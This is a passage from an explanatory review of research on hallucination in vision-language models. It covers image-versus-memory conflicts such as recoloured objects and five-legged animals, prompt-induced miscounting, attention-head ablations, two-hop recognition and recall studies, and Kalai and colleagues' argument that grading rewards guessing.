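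To test whether the model uses the picture-favouring heads for any visual task, the researchers suppressed these heads' attention to the image while the models answered POPE's yes/no questions about objects. Accuracy did not change in either model, but it fell to chance when the researchers removed the image entirely. Ordinary object recognition therefore doesn't depend on these heads, although other heads may have compensated for their loss. An explanation of knowledge conflicts also does not necessarily explain why a model reports a car that isn't in an ordinary photograph.

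The heads respond to the part of the picture that causes the conflict. In 20 Gemma 3 examples, they attended to the unusual object a median of 4.4 times as much as to the background, while random heads attended to the object slightly less than to the background. In LLaVA-NeXT, deleting the 10–30% of image patches that these heads attended to most made common-sense answers much more frequent.

### Is vision the default?

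Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, separated the two sources of an answer by changing the question. They used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" (blue) or what colour a strawberry "usually" is (red). The "usually" question is about the world, so a model that answers "blue" makes a factuality error because of the image.

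Five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, correctly answered at least 86% of questions about an object's colour "here", in the picture, even when the picture had been recoloured. When asked what colour the object "usually" is, they were right more than 91% of the time with normal pictures but only 18–56% of the time with recoloured ones. The typical error with colours was therefore to follow the image too much.

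To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching between the runs with the two questions, on the same recoloured picture. If $\Delta$ is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue", the effect of a component is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where the source is the run that supplies the activation and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose "red" leads by 4 in the "usually" run and "blue" leads by 4 in the "here" run. If copying a head's output from the "here" run reduces the lead of "red" to 2, then $R=(2-4)/(-4-4)=0.25$, so this head alone accounts for a quarter of the difference.

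Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Lietzow and colleagues then switched off the 8 to 24 heads in each model that most promoted the answer from the source run. This changed 68–96% of the correct "usually" answers, typically from red to blue, but only 0.8–7.5% of the correct "here" answers. They conclude that a VLM answers from the image by default and needs a few later heads to bring in stored knowledge.

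The pattern also appeared with pictures from the collection that includes the wolf. When the researchers searched for heads from scratch with these pictures, they recovered 66 of the 74 heads found with colours across the five models. Switching off the heads from this search changed 38–59% of knowledge-based answers and 4–14% of image-based ones. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, with only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

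Because the two runs differ in the question, some of these heads may carry the instruction to answer about what is usual rather than the knowledge that strawberries are red, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Without that instruction, the model would describe the picture. When the researchers kept the question the same and changed the picture, they found a largely overlapping set of heads, and switching these off changed up to 41% of the image-based answers in one model. Answers from the image are still more robust than answers from memory, but in some models they also depend on particular heads.

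### Five-legged dogs

Counting gives the opposite result. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, with changes such as an extra leg on an animal, an extra stripe on the Adidas logo or an extra row on a chessboard. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

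The models did worst on game boards and animals. On images of 91 animals with an extra leg, they counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. People could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image barely helped.

Newer models still make these errors. *PriVE-Bench*, a test introduced in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), includes counting in altered images. For *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares results from the three tests. The last column gives the share of answers on altered images that matched the familiar answer, such as the usual number.

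| Test | Who answered | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images | Familiar answer, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias (Vo and colleagues) | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| PriVE-Bench, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| PriVE-Bench, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
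| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% | – |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9% | 97.5% | – |

The best models in CounterCount were open. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 64.6% on the altered images, and Qwen3.8 (27 billion) scored 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for these tests, but switching it on in four open models raised scores by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

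How often a model follows its expectations instead of an image depends heavily on which pictures a test includes. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70–90% on four older tests of conflicts between images and expectations, but only 22.3% on a new one in *SABRE* (2026).

### Bad counting or too much memory?

The models may be able to count but rely on memory instead. In CounterCount, 77% of the wrong answers on altered images were the usual number, whereas miscounting should produce a wider range of errors. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals but nearly 100% on an animal counting test where prior expectations weren't misleading. Training on simple drawings with varying numbers of legs raised their scores on the altered animals to 22–35%. Gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent.

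Vo and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of a small LLaVA-OneVision model to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probes were 95.3% accurate on the vision encoder's output and 89.1% accurate at the last layer of the backbone. The model itself was right 49.7% of the time, about chance, because it almost always answered with the usual number of legs. Information that distinguishes the two groups therefore reached the end of the network without affecting the answer. That information may not be the number of legs, however, because an image generator had added the fifth leg, and a probe trained on thousands of these pictures could have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

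In CounterCount, Qwen3-VL-8B directed 35% more attention to the altered parts of the image when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. But increasing attention to those parts raised the average accuracy of the 14 open models by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. Too little attention can therefore explain only a small part of the problem.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced names in the question with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change. They infer that the expectation comes at least partly from vision. This inference is reasonable, but the language backbone may still supply the number, because a model that has recognised a parrot in the picture can recall facts about parrots without the word appearing in the question.

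Models rely more on memory when the evidence is harder to see. A missing leg leaves only an empty space, so it is harder to see than an extra tail. Models gave the usual number of parts for 64–67% of images with a missing part, compared with 22–36% of images with an extra part.

This may also explain why the results for strawberries and dogs are so different. A strawberry's colour is visible all over it, but an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture and matters only if the model counts. In the two sets of experiments, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL almost always reported the colour shown when an object had been recoloured, yet never reported the right number of legs on the altered animals. The same model can therefore follow the image in one conflict and its stored knowledge in another, and any default preference for the image holds only when the visual evidence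 is easy to use.

### When the prompt contradicts the image

Sometimes two parts of the input contradict each other. If a user asks a model to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three, the correct number cannot come from what the model learned in training. Its answer has to follow either the user's words or the image, as it does when a question falsely assumes that a batter is wearing a cap.

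Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested how three models of about 7 billion parameters respond when a prompt contradicts a picture. They used only pictures whose objects a model had counted correctly when asked directly, then asked it to describe the objects using a prompt that overstated their number by one to five. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number and followed the prompt in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four, they followed it in up to 80–90% of cases. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

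The researchers then disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with an average, to find the heads that most often made the model give the true number when disabled. They then disabled the top few together.

| Model | Heads removed | Prompt's number given | True number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
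| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

The paper describes this as a reduction of at least 40%, which is true in percentage points, but the relative reduction in error was 84–97%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had only a small effect. When a prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, removing the selected heads cut the share of answers that repeated the wrong colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. POPE accuracy hardly changed, so these heads, like those in the wolf experiment, are not essential for ordinary questions about objects.

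Removing the heads affected each model differently. When a prompt gave the right number in digits, Qwen2-VL became more likely to answer in digits too, while Janus-Pro became more likely to write the number as a word. LLaVA-OneVision directed much more attention to the image, and its accuracy at ordinary counting rose from 76.9% to 81.2%. The removal therefore mainly stopped Janus-Pro from copying the form of the prompt, while in LLaVA-OneVision it seems to have increased the use of the image as well.

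The most influential heads were in the first layer, whereas those for the blue strawberry and the wolf were in late layers. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision shared the two strongest heads and half of their top ten. The two models have different vision encoders but the same backbone, Qwen2, so these heads probably come from it. Copying a false number from a prompt may therefore be a behavior of the text model that persists after developers add vision.

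Rudman and colleagues found that models followed the prompt more often when they were less certain of the true number. The correlation was moderate for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. This fits the results on altered images, where models also relied more on other sources when the visual evidence was harder to use.

### When a caption contradicts the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each. They showed each model pictures with contradicting captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked what either the picture or the caption depicted. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the picture even when asked about the caption. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the caption on some sets of pictures.

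Qwen2.5-VL did well on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it often reported the caption instead of the image. Their images are only 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may again be the reason, although Hua and colleagues did not test this.

Probes could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label from the models' activations, and could detect almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The researchers then grouped the activations by similarity. A model usually answered well about the source, picture or caption, whose labels the groups matched better. The difference between the two matches correlated with accuracy at 0.94. The activations therefore contained information from both sources, but were organised more around one than the other.

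In Qwen2.5-VL, some attention heads always promoted the picture's answer and others always promoted the caption's. A third kind, which Hua and colleagues call router heads, promoted whichever answer the question asked for. Multiplying one router head's output by ten improved answers about both pictures and captions on nearly all the datasets.

More recent models vary just as much. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.89 for resisting altered captions of scientific figures, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74. Phi-4 Multimodal repeated the altered caption in 95% of cases.

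Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, tested four open models on locating items in screenshots. They added a sentence that said the item had previously been somewhere else. This sentence overturned between 4% and 34% of the answers that had been correct without it, while irrelevant text overturned at most 4%. In most of the new errors, the models gave the outdated location.

The sentence changed the models' activations in similar ways across screenshots. For each late layer of each model, the researchers found 16 directions that captured much of this change. Partly reversing the change along these directions corrected 60 of 66 errors, while a control edit of the same size at right angles to them corrected only 20. The method needs a second run with irrelevant text to determine what to reverse, so it helps locate the sentence's influence but could not easily prevent such errors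 in practice.

### How much do the mechanisms have in common?

The clearest similarity between text and images is that attention heads bring evidence from the input to the last position, while feed-forward layers tend to support the stored answer. Ortu and colleagues found this in VLMs using methods developed for text models. With both text and images, a model can also have the necessary information and still give the expected answer, as with Fermi and Einstein or the five-legged animals.

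Researchers disagree more about how models balance the input against memory. Lietzow and colleagues found that models follow the image by default, and contrast this with a 2024 study by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, which found a more even balance between retrieved text and memory in text models. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and the balance varies widely even among images. Models usually report correctly that a strawberry is blue, but almost never that an animal has five legs. A difference between an image study and a text study therefore can't be attributed to modality unless the evidence was equally easy to use in both.

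Models can share a division of labour without sharing the same heads. The best evidence for shared heads comes from the prompts that overstated a number, where two VLMs with the same backbone used many of the same heads. However, Rudman and colleagues did not test Qwen2 without images. One could give it a written list of three waterlilies, ask it to describe the four waterlilies on the list, and remove those heads. If the error disappeared, the heads would be part of a general mechanism for copying from prompts.

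None of these studies compared a contradicting document with a contradicting picture in the same VLM. Researchers could do so with the article about Rex, rewritten to mention each leg separately instead of using the word "five", so that the model had to count in both cases. They could then find the heads that support "five" when the model reads the article, switch them off and show it the photograph. If the model changed its answer to "four" both times, the two conflicts would share a mechanism. If it changed its answer only for the article, text and images would use separate circuits despite the similar division of labour. The test requires a VLM that answers "five" for the photograph before any heads are switched off, and most do not, so the experiment may have to begin with blue strawberries.

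## What goes wrong when a question needs both sight and memory?

Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of Robin Williams and asks, "Where was this actor born?" The answer, Chicago, isn't in the picture. The model has to recognise the actor and then recall his birthplace, so researchers call this a two-hop question. Asking "Where was Robin Williams born?" removes only the first hop.

If the model answers "New York" whether it is given the picture or the name, it has fabricated a fact, and the picture probably contributed little to the error. If it answers "Chicago" only when given the name, the fact was in its weights, and the error arose somewhere between processing the picture and retrieving the fact.

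Leaving lucky guesses aside, the accuracy on photographs is a product:

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{recognises the actor})\times P(\text{recalls the birthplace}\mid\text{recognises the actor})$$

If a model recognises 80% of actors from photographs, and can give the birthplaces of 60% of those when told their names, it should get 48% of questions right when asked for the birthplace of an actor in a photograph. If it gets only 30% right, recall is harder for it from a picture than from a name.

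### How much does a picture cost?

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this loss in seven VLMs, including GPT-4V and several LLaVA models. They used landmarks, dishes and everyday things such as beetles and trains instead of actors. For each model, they kept a question only if the model could name the thing from the picture and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped any question the model still got right when given random pixels without the name, because that answer must have been a guess.

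Relying on the picture instead of the name halved the models' recall on the remaining questions, from 84.7% correct with the name and a meaningless picture to 42.05% with the real picture and no name.

The selection of questions somewhat favours the name, because the model had already answered every question correctly when given the name. But accuracy fell by only about 15 percentage points when the model was asked by name again, so lucky first answers can't explain a drop of 58 points.

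The researchers also tested handwritten digits. The models solved 98.7% of sums such as "5 + 17", but only 31.3% when the question was "the digit in the image + 17". These sums don't require any fact about the world, so the weakness seems to affect any further step that uses what the model has recognised, not just recalling a fact such as a birthplace.

Some models lose much less accuracy than others when a question shows its subject in a picture instead of naming it. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built PopVQA, a set of questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. On questions about subjects each model could name, LLaVA-1.5 scored 45.3% with names and 27.6% with pictures, while Qwen2-VL scored 47.6% and 43.3%.

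When asked for the spouse, parent or child of the person in a picture, the models often gave the person's own name. They had identified the person but did not go on to name the relative. Sometimes the picture hinted at the answer, as when a French national team uniform suggested which language an athlete spoke. Such clues can make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Does recognition come too late?

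In a text model, early feed-forward layers add stored facts to the vector for a name, but a photograph contains no name for those layers to process. Cohen and colleagues suggested that a VLM uses so many layers to identify the person in a picture that too few remain to recall facts about them.

Researchers tested at which layer the identity of a picture's subject reaches the rest of the prompt. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on two pictures, for example one of the basketball player LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at the image positions in the first run with those from the second. When they did this at any layer up to 14 of 32, the model always named the subject of the second picture. From about layer 20, it mostly named the subject of the first, so by then the identity had moved to later positions in the prompt.

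*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 14 VLMs. The researchers started with 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia, such as which country a glacier is in. They first asked each VLM to name what the picture showed and discarded any question whose picture the VLM misidentified. For Pixtral-12B, this removed about 24% of the questions. The VLM then answered each remaining question from the picture, and its original backbone answered from the name, until each pair had 1,000 valid questions. Natively multimodal models, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, answered both versions themselves.

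The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. For the last two columns, the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. When there was a picture, the reasoning had to identify what the picture showed.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
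| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, like the two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the LLaVA models lost more than a third of their accuracy. A VLM could also do worse than its backbone because training on images erased some facts. That can't be the whole explanation for LLaVA-1.5, since Cohen and colleagues found that the same VLM was much less accurate when a subject was pictured than when it was named.

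Next, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers that each model relies on. They added noise to the name or the image, and estimated how much each layer's output contributed to the change in the answer:

$$a=\Big|\sum_d G_d\,\big(H_d^{\text{clean}}-H_d^{\text{noisy}}\big)\Big|$$

$H_d$ is the $d$-th number in the layer's output at one position, and $G_d$ measures how strongly the difference between the clean and noisy predictions depends on that number. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every layer.

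The text models used the early layers at the name and the middle and late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL used the same two places when given a picture, but the three LLaVA models used only the middle and late layers at the last position.

Venhoff and colleagues got a matching result with probes, which they trained to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed from the activations at the positions of the question. The probes did poorly in the LLaVA models until the middle-to-late layers, but did well from the start in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. *VLMs Need Words* also reports that familiar things gradually become more explicit across the language model's layers.

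As a causal test, the researchers took questions that a backbone answered correctly but the LLaVA model built on it got wrong. They copied the outputs of the backbone's early feed-forward layers, computed from the name, into the early layers of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

The experiment shows that the VLM can use these facts when it receives them early enough. It is weaker evidence that lateness caused the errors, because the researchers chose where to insert the outputs by calculating which position would most favour the backbone's answer, which was correct on these questions. A more direct test of timing, giving the VLM's early layers its own activations from later layers, corrected only 13% of the errors, perhaps because the copied activations didn't yet contain a clear identity.

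A result from Cohen and colleagues also complicates the idea that the model runs out of layers. In two LLaVA variants, some pictures could be identified from image activations in the first five layers. If having too few layers left were the main problem, the gap between picture and name should have been smaller for these pictures, but it was slightly larger (18 points, compared with 15–17 for the rest). The identity may be available early at the image positions but still reach the question late.

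### What happens when the model names the actor first

If recognition comes too late, the model should do better when it writes "This is Robin Williams" before answering, because the early layers can then process the name as ordinary text on the next run. With the reasoning prompt, Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% and scored higher than its backbone. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of its gap, while the 7B version got slightly worse, often because its answers became less orderly.

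Across all 14 models, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names. The explanation predicts this larger gain for pictures. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though it had almost no gap to close and the probes found the identity in its early layers, so writing the name must help in other ways too. The prompt also asked for background knowledge, which may have helped the model recall facts it would otherwise have missed.

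### Sorting the wrong answers

All these studies removed questions where the model didn't recognise what it saw. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested five-legged animals) kept those questions and sorted the errors by cause. They tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama-3.2-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL) on questions from PopVQA and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. They dropped any question that one of the models could answer when shown a blank white picture.

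They call their method an attribution tree, because each test decides which one comes next. For the photograph of Robin Williams, it works like this:

1. The model is asked whether the person is Robin Williams, and then the same question with three other celebrities' names. It has to say yes to the first and no to the rest. Otherwise the label is "unknown entity".
2. If it passes, it gets the original question, "Where was this actor born?" A correct answer counts as a success.
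3. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the name in it, and the photograph still there. If it now says "Chicago", the label is "unrecallable fact". If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact".

The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of all questions.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
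| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Success (best model) | 34.9 | 20.8 |

Missing facts were usually the largest category. These ranges imply that recognition failures made up less than a third of each model's errors on each set of questions. Of these categories, late recognition could explain the unrecallable facts.

The labels describe how a model behaves and don't establish what it has stored. Strong text models often fail to recall facts they demonstrably learned, so some "unknown" facts may be in the weights even though the model can't recall them when given the name. A model may also pass the first test with only a rough idea of what the picture shows, because the three other names are picked at random within a category. An alternative to Robin Williams could be someone who looks nothing like him.

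### Why another study blames recognition

Min, Kim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (November 2026). They gave four VLMs that think before they answer 1,257 questions from the ViQuAE benchmark. Another language model read each wrong answer and its reasoning, and judged whether the VLM had mistaken the person or thing in the picture for another. On average, 76.3% of the errors were recognition failures. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly.

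| | Vo and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open VLMs, 7–12 billion parameters, from 2024–2025 | Four thinking VLMs, 9–30 billion parameters, from 2026 |
| Questions | PopVQA and iNaturalist | ViQuAE |
| Test of recognition | Say yes to the right name and no to three others | Come up with the right identity while reasoning |
| Recognition failures | Less than a third of errors | 76.3% of errors |

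Differences between the recognition tests account for some of the disagreement. Suppose a model mistakes Robin Williams for another comedian and gives that man's birthplace, but answers "yes" when asked whether the photograph shows Robin Williams. Min and colleagues would count this as a failure of recognition. In the attribution tree, the model passes the recognition test, and if it also answers "Chicago" when given Williams's name, the error counts as an unrecallable fact.

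In *Ground Then Rank*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could identify the subjects of 2,322 pictures. It was right 25.5% of the time when it had to come up with the name itself, and 40.2% when choosing from a list of candidates. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 23.4% and 58.0%. The list gave some help beyond reminding the model of a name, because the candidates came from an image search and the prompt included the search's similarity scores. Even so, a model evidently recognises many things that it can't name unprompted.

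The questions also differ in how obscure the facts are. The models tested by Min and colleagues could answer most of the questions they had failed once they were given the name, but the published ranges for the attribution tree imply that adding the name corrected only 17–36% of the errors on recognised entities. One iNaturalist question is how tall a sweet cherry tree grows, and a model can recognise the tree without having learned its height. PopVQA covers popular people and things, which are easier to recognise.

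Newer models also lack the necessary facts when the questions are hard enough. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of one of the thinking models, on two sets of 500 questions. The model correctly named what was in the picture 35% and 47% of the time, but answered only 6% and 11% of the questions correctly. When it was given the name, it still answered only 8% and 14% correctly. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to match one on a fixed list. Even so, better recognition alone would have improved the results very little on these questions.

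*GraphSeer*'s figures also show that the two hops are not independent. If the model knew as much about the things it could name as about the rest, its accuracy from pictures on the first set would be about 35% of 8%, or 2.8%, but it was 6%. Some of those answers may have been guesses, but the model probably recognises mainly the things it also knows facts about. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA variants, when given the name of the thing pictured, could answer more questions about the things they identified early from pictures.

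The third difference is thinking. A model that reasons at length will usually write down its best guess at the actor's name, which removes much of the problem of late recognition. Thinking also helps text models recall facts. Both effects reduce errors in the second hop, so a larger share of the remaining errors would come from the first hop, even if face recognition got no worse.

The studies can't show how much each difference contributes, because they change all three at once. Running both recognition tests on the same wrong answers from one thinking model would at least show how much depends on the test.

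### Recognition also needs memory

A model can see a face perfectly well and still not recognise the person, so not every failure of recognition is a failure of vision. To recognise Robin Williams, it must have learned what he looks like and be able to retrieve his name when it sees his face.

Min and colleagues tested this retrieval directly. They used pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it had the necessary knowledge. They took a failed attempt, cut the reasoning off just before the first wrong name, inserted a sentence about the picture, and let the model continue.

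Some of the inserted sentences mentioned an identifying detail, such as a pair of keys that points to Saint Peter in a painting of two bearded men. These clues raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. After the model had written a wrong name, a clue still added 7.2 points.

The clues came from a stronger model that knew the answer, so a VLM couldn't supply them to itself as easily. But a detail that helps a VLM recall a name works much like a reworded question that helps a text model recall a fact. Some of the 76.3% may therefore be failures of recall in the first hop. Others may be failures to notice the keys at all. The experiment doesn't separate the two because the inserted sentence both points out the detail and cues the name.

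### Can the causes be told apart inside the model?

The cause of a wrong birthplace can thus be perceptual, factual, or in the link between the two. Follow-up questions can usually identify the cause, as the attribution tree shows. Vo and colleagues also asked whether it can be identified from the model's activations before the model starts its answer.

They trained a separate probe for each branch of the tree. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores about the percentage of cases that are positive, so the chance level differs from task to task.

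| What the probe predicts | Last image position | Last eight prompt positions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | 86.7 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| If so, will it answer correctly? | 36.0 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| If not, would the name help? | 33.2 | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Activations at the image best predicted whether the model recognized the subject, and activations at the end of the prompt best predicted whether it then answered correctly. The two failures therefore leave different traces in the same model, which is good evidence that they are distinct. But part of the pattern follows from how the models work. The image usually comes before the question, and when it does, activations at the image can't draw on the question. They may indicate that the image shows Robin Williams, but not whether the user wants his birthplace or his height.

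The last row shows that once a model has recognised the actor and is about to give a wrong answer, the probes can barely distinguish a fact it lacks from one it can't retrieve when given a picture. Ashok and colleagues had more success with a similar problem. Their probes on a LLaVA model detected when it would fail to use a picture, with 92.6% accuracy on landmarks, compared with 52.8% for always giving the more common answer. But the researchers had already removed every fact the model didn't know, so the probes only had to separate right answers from wrong ones.

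Vo and colleagues then used the predicted cause to choose a remedy, with GPT-5 as a helper:

- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 identified the person or thing and described it briefly.
- For an unrecallable fact, the VLM named the entity itself and GPT-5 only put that name into the question.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied relevant facts about the entity the VLM had named.

A fourth branch covered pictures that the researchers had blurred and degraded until the model no longer recognised them. GPT-5 then repaired these pictures.

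Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Gemma 3, for instance, went from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA. Most of the gain usually came from the unknown facts, where a much stronger model may have provided the answer, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how well the probes identified the cause. The unrecallable facts are better evidence because they also contributed to the gain, even though the VLM received no new information about the actor, only its own identification written into the question.

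## Does guessing instead of admitting ignorance explain both errors?

A model that can't retrieve Robin Williams's birthplace could answer "I don't know", and a model that can't make out a shape behind a dog could leave it out of the caption. Both errors happen partly because the model guesses instead. The best-known explanation is that training and testing reward guesses. Kalai and colleagues, writing about language models in general, proved that learning to imitate text produces errors and argued that benchmark grading preserves them. Their argument about grading also applies to many questions about images, but the strongest part of their proof concerns rare facts, so it doesn't apply to an object in plain view.

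### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues ask whether a base model, which has learned to imitate a body of text but is not yet an assistant, has to make errors if it imitates that text well. They assume every statement in the text is true. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by repeating training sentences word for word, but it would then imitate the text badly.

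To find out, they compare writing with the task of labelling statements as valid or wrong. Half of the statements to be labelled come from the training distribution and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, $1/\min_c|E_c|$. The error rates on the two tasks are related by

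$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are wrong.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- $|V_c|$ and $|E_c|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a prompt $c$. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005.
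- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that they make up.

If a model labels 10% of birthday statements wrongly and is well calibrated, at least 19.5% of its answers are wrong.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the labelling task. Suppose, for a single prompt, that the model gives 10% of the possible errors a probability above $1/|E|$. Their probabilities add up to more than 10%, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time, but mislabelling them adds only 5 percentage points to the labelling error. Valid statements that the model rates too low have a similar effect, because a calibrated model has to give the missing probability to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are wrong.

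Base models tend to be well calibrated because training would otherwise correct them. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down would reduce the training loss. The result doesn't mean a finished assistant must make errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates but is not calibrated in this sense.

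### Facts that appear only once

The inequality becomes more specific for what the paper calls arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. Birthdays are a good example, because no number of other people's birthdays helps to predict Adam Kalai's. Let $s$ be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

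$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Suppose there are 100 million examples, and 20% of them give a person's birthday that appears in no other example. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated base model makes errors on at least 18% of questions.

This floor builds on an idea from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how often the next item will be new. If one in five birthday mentions in the training text is the only mention of that person's birthday, about one in five new birthday questions will be about someone whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A calibrated model answers these questions about as often as such questions are answered in the training text, and almost every answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the floor, so the floor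 is nearly exact.

The first inequality also applies to errors about text in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model rather than a missing fact.

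### Why grading rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing instead. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine score answers as simply right or wrong, and the tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

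They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with no points for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

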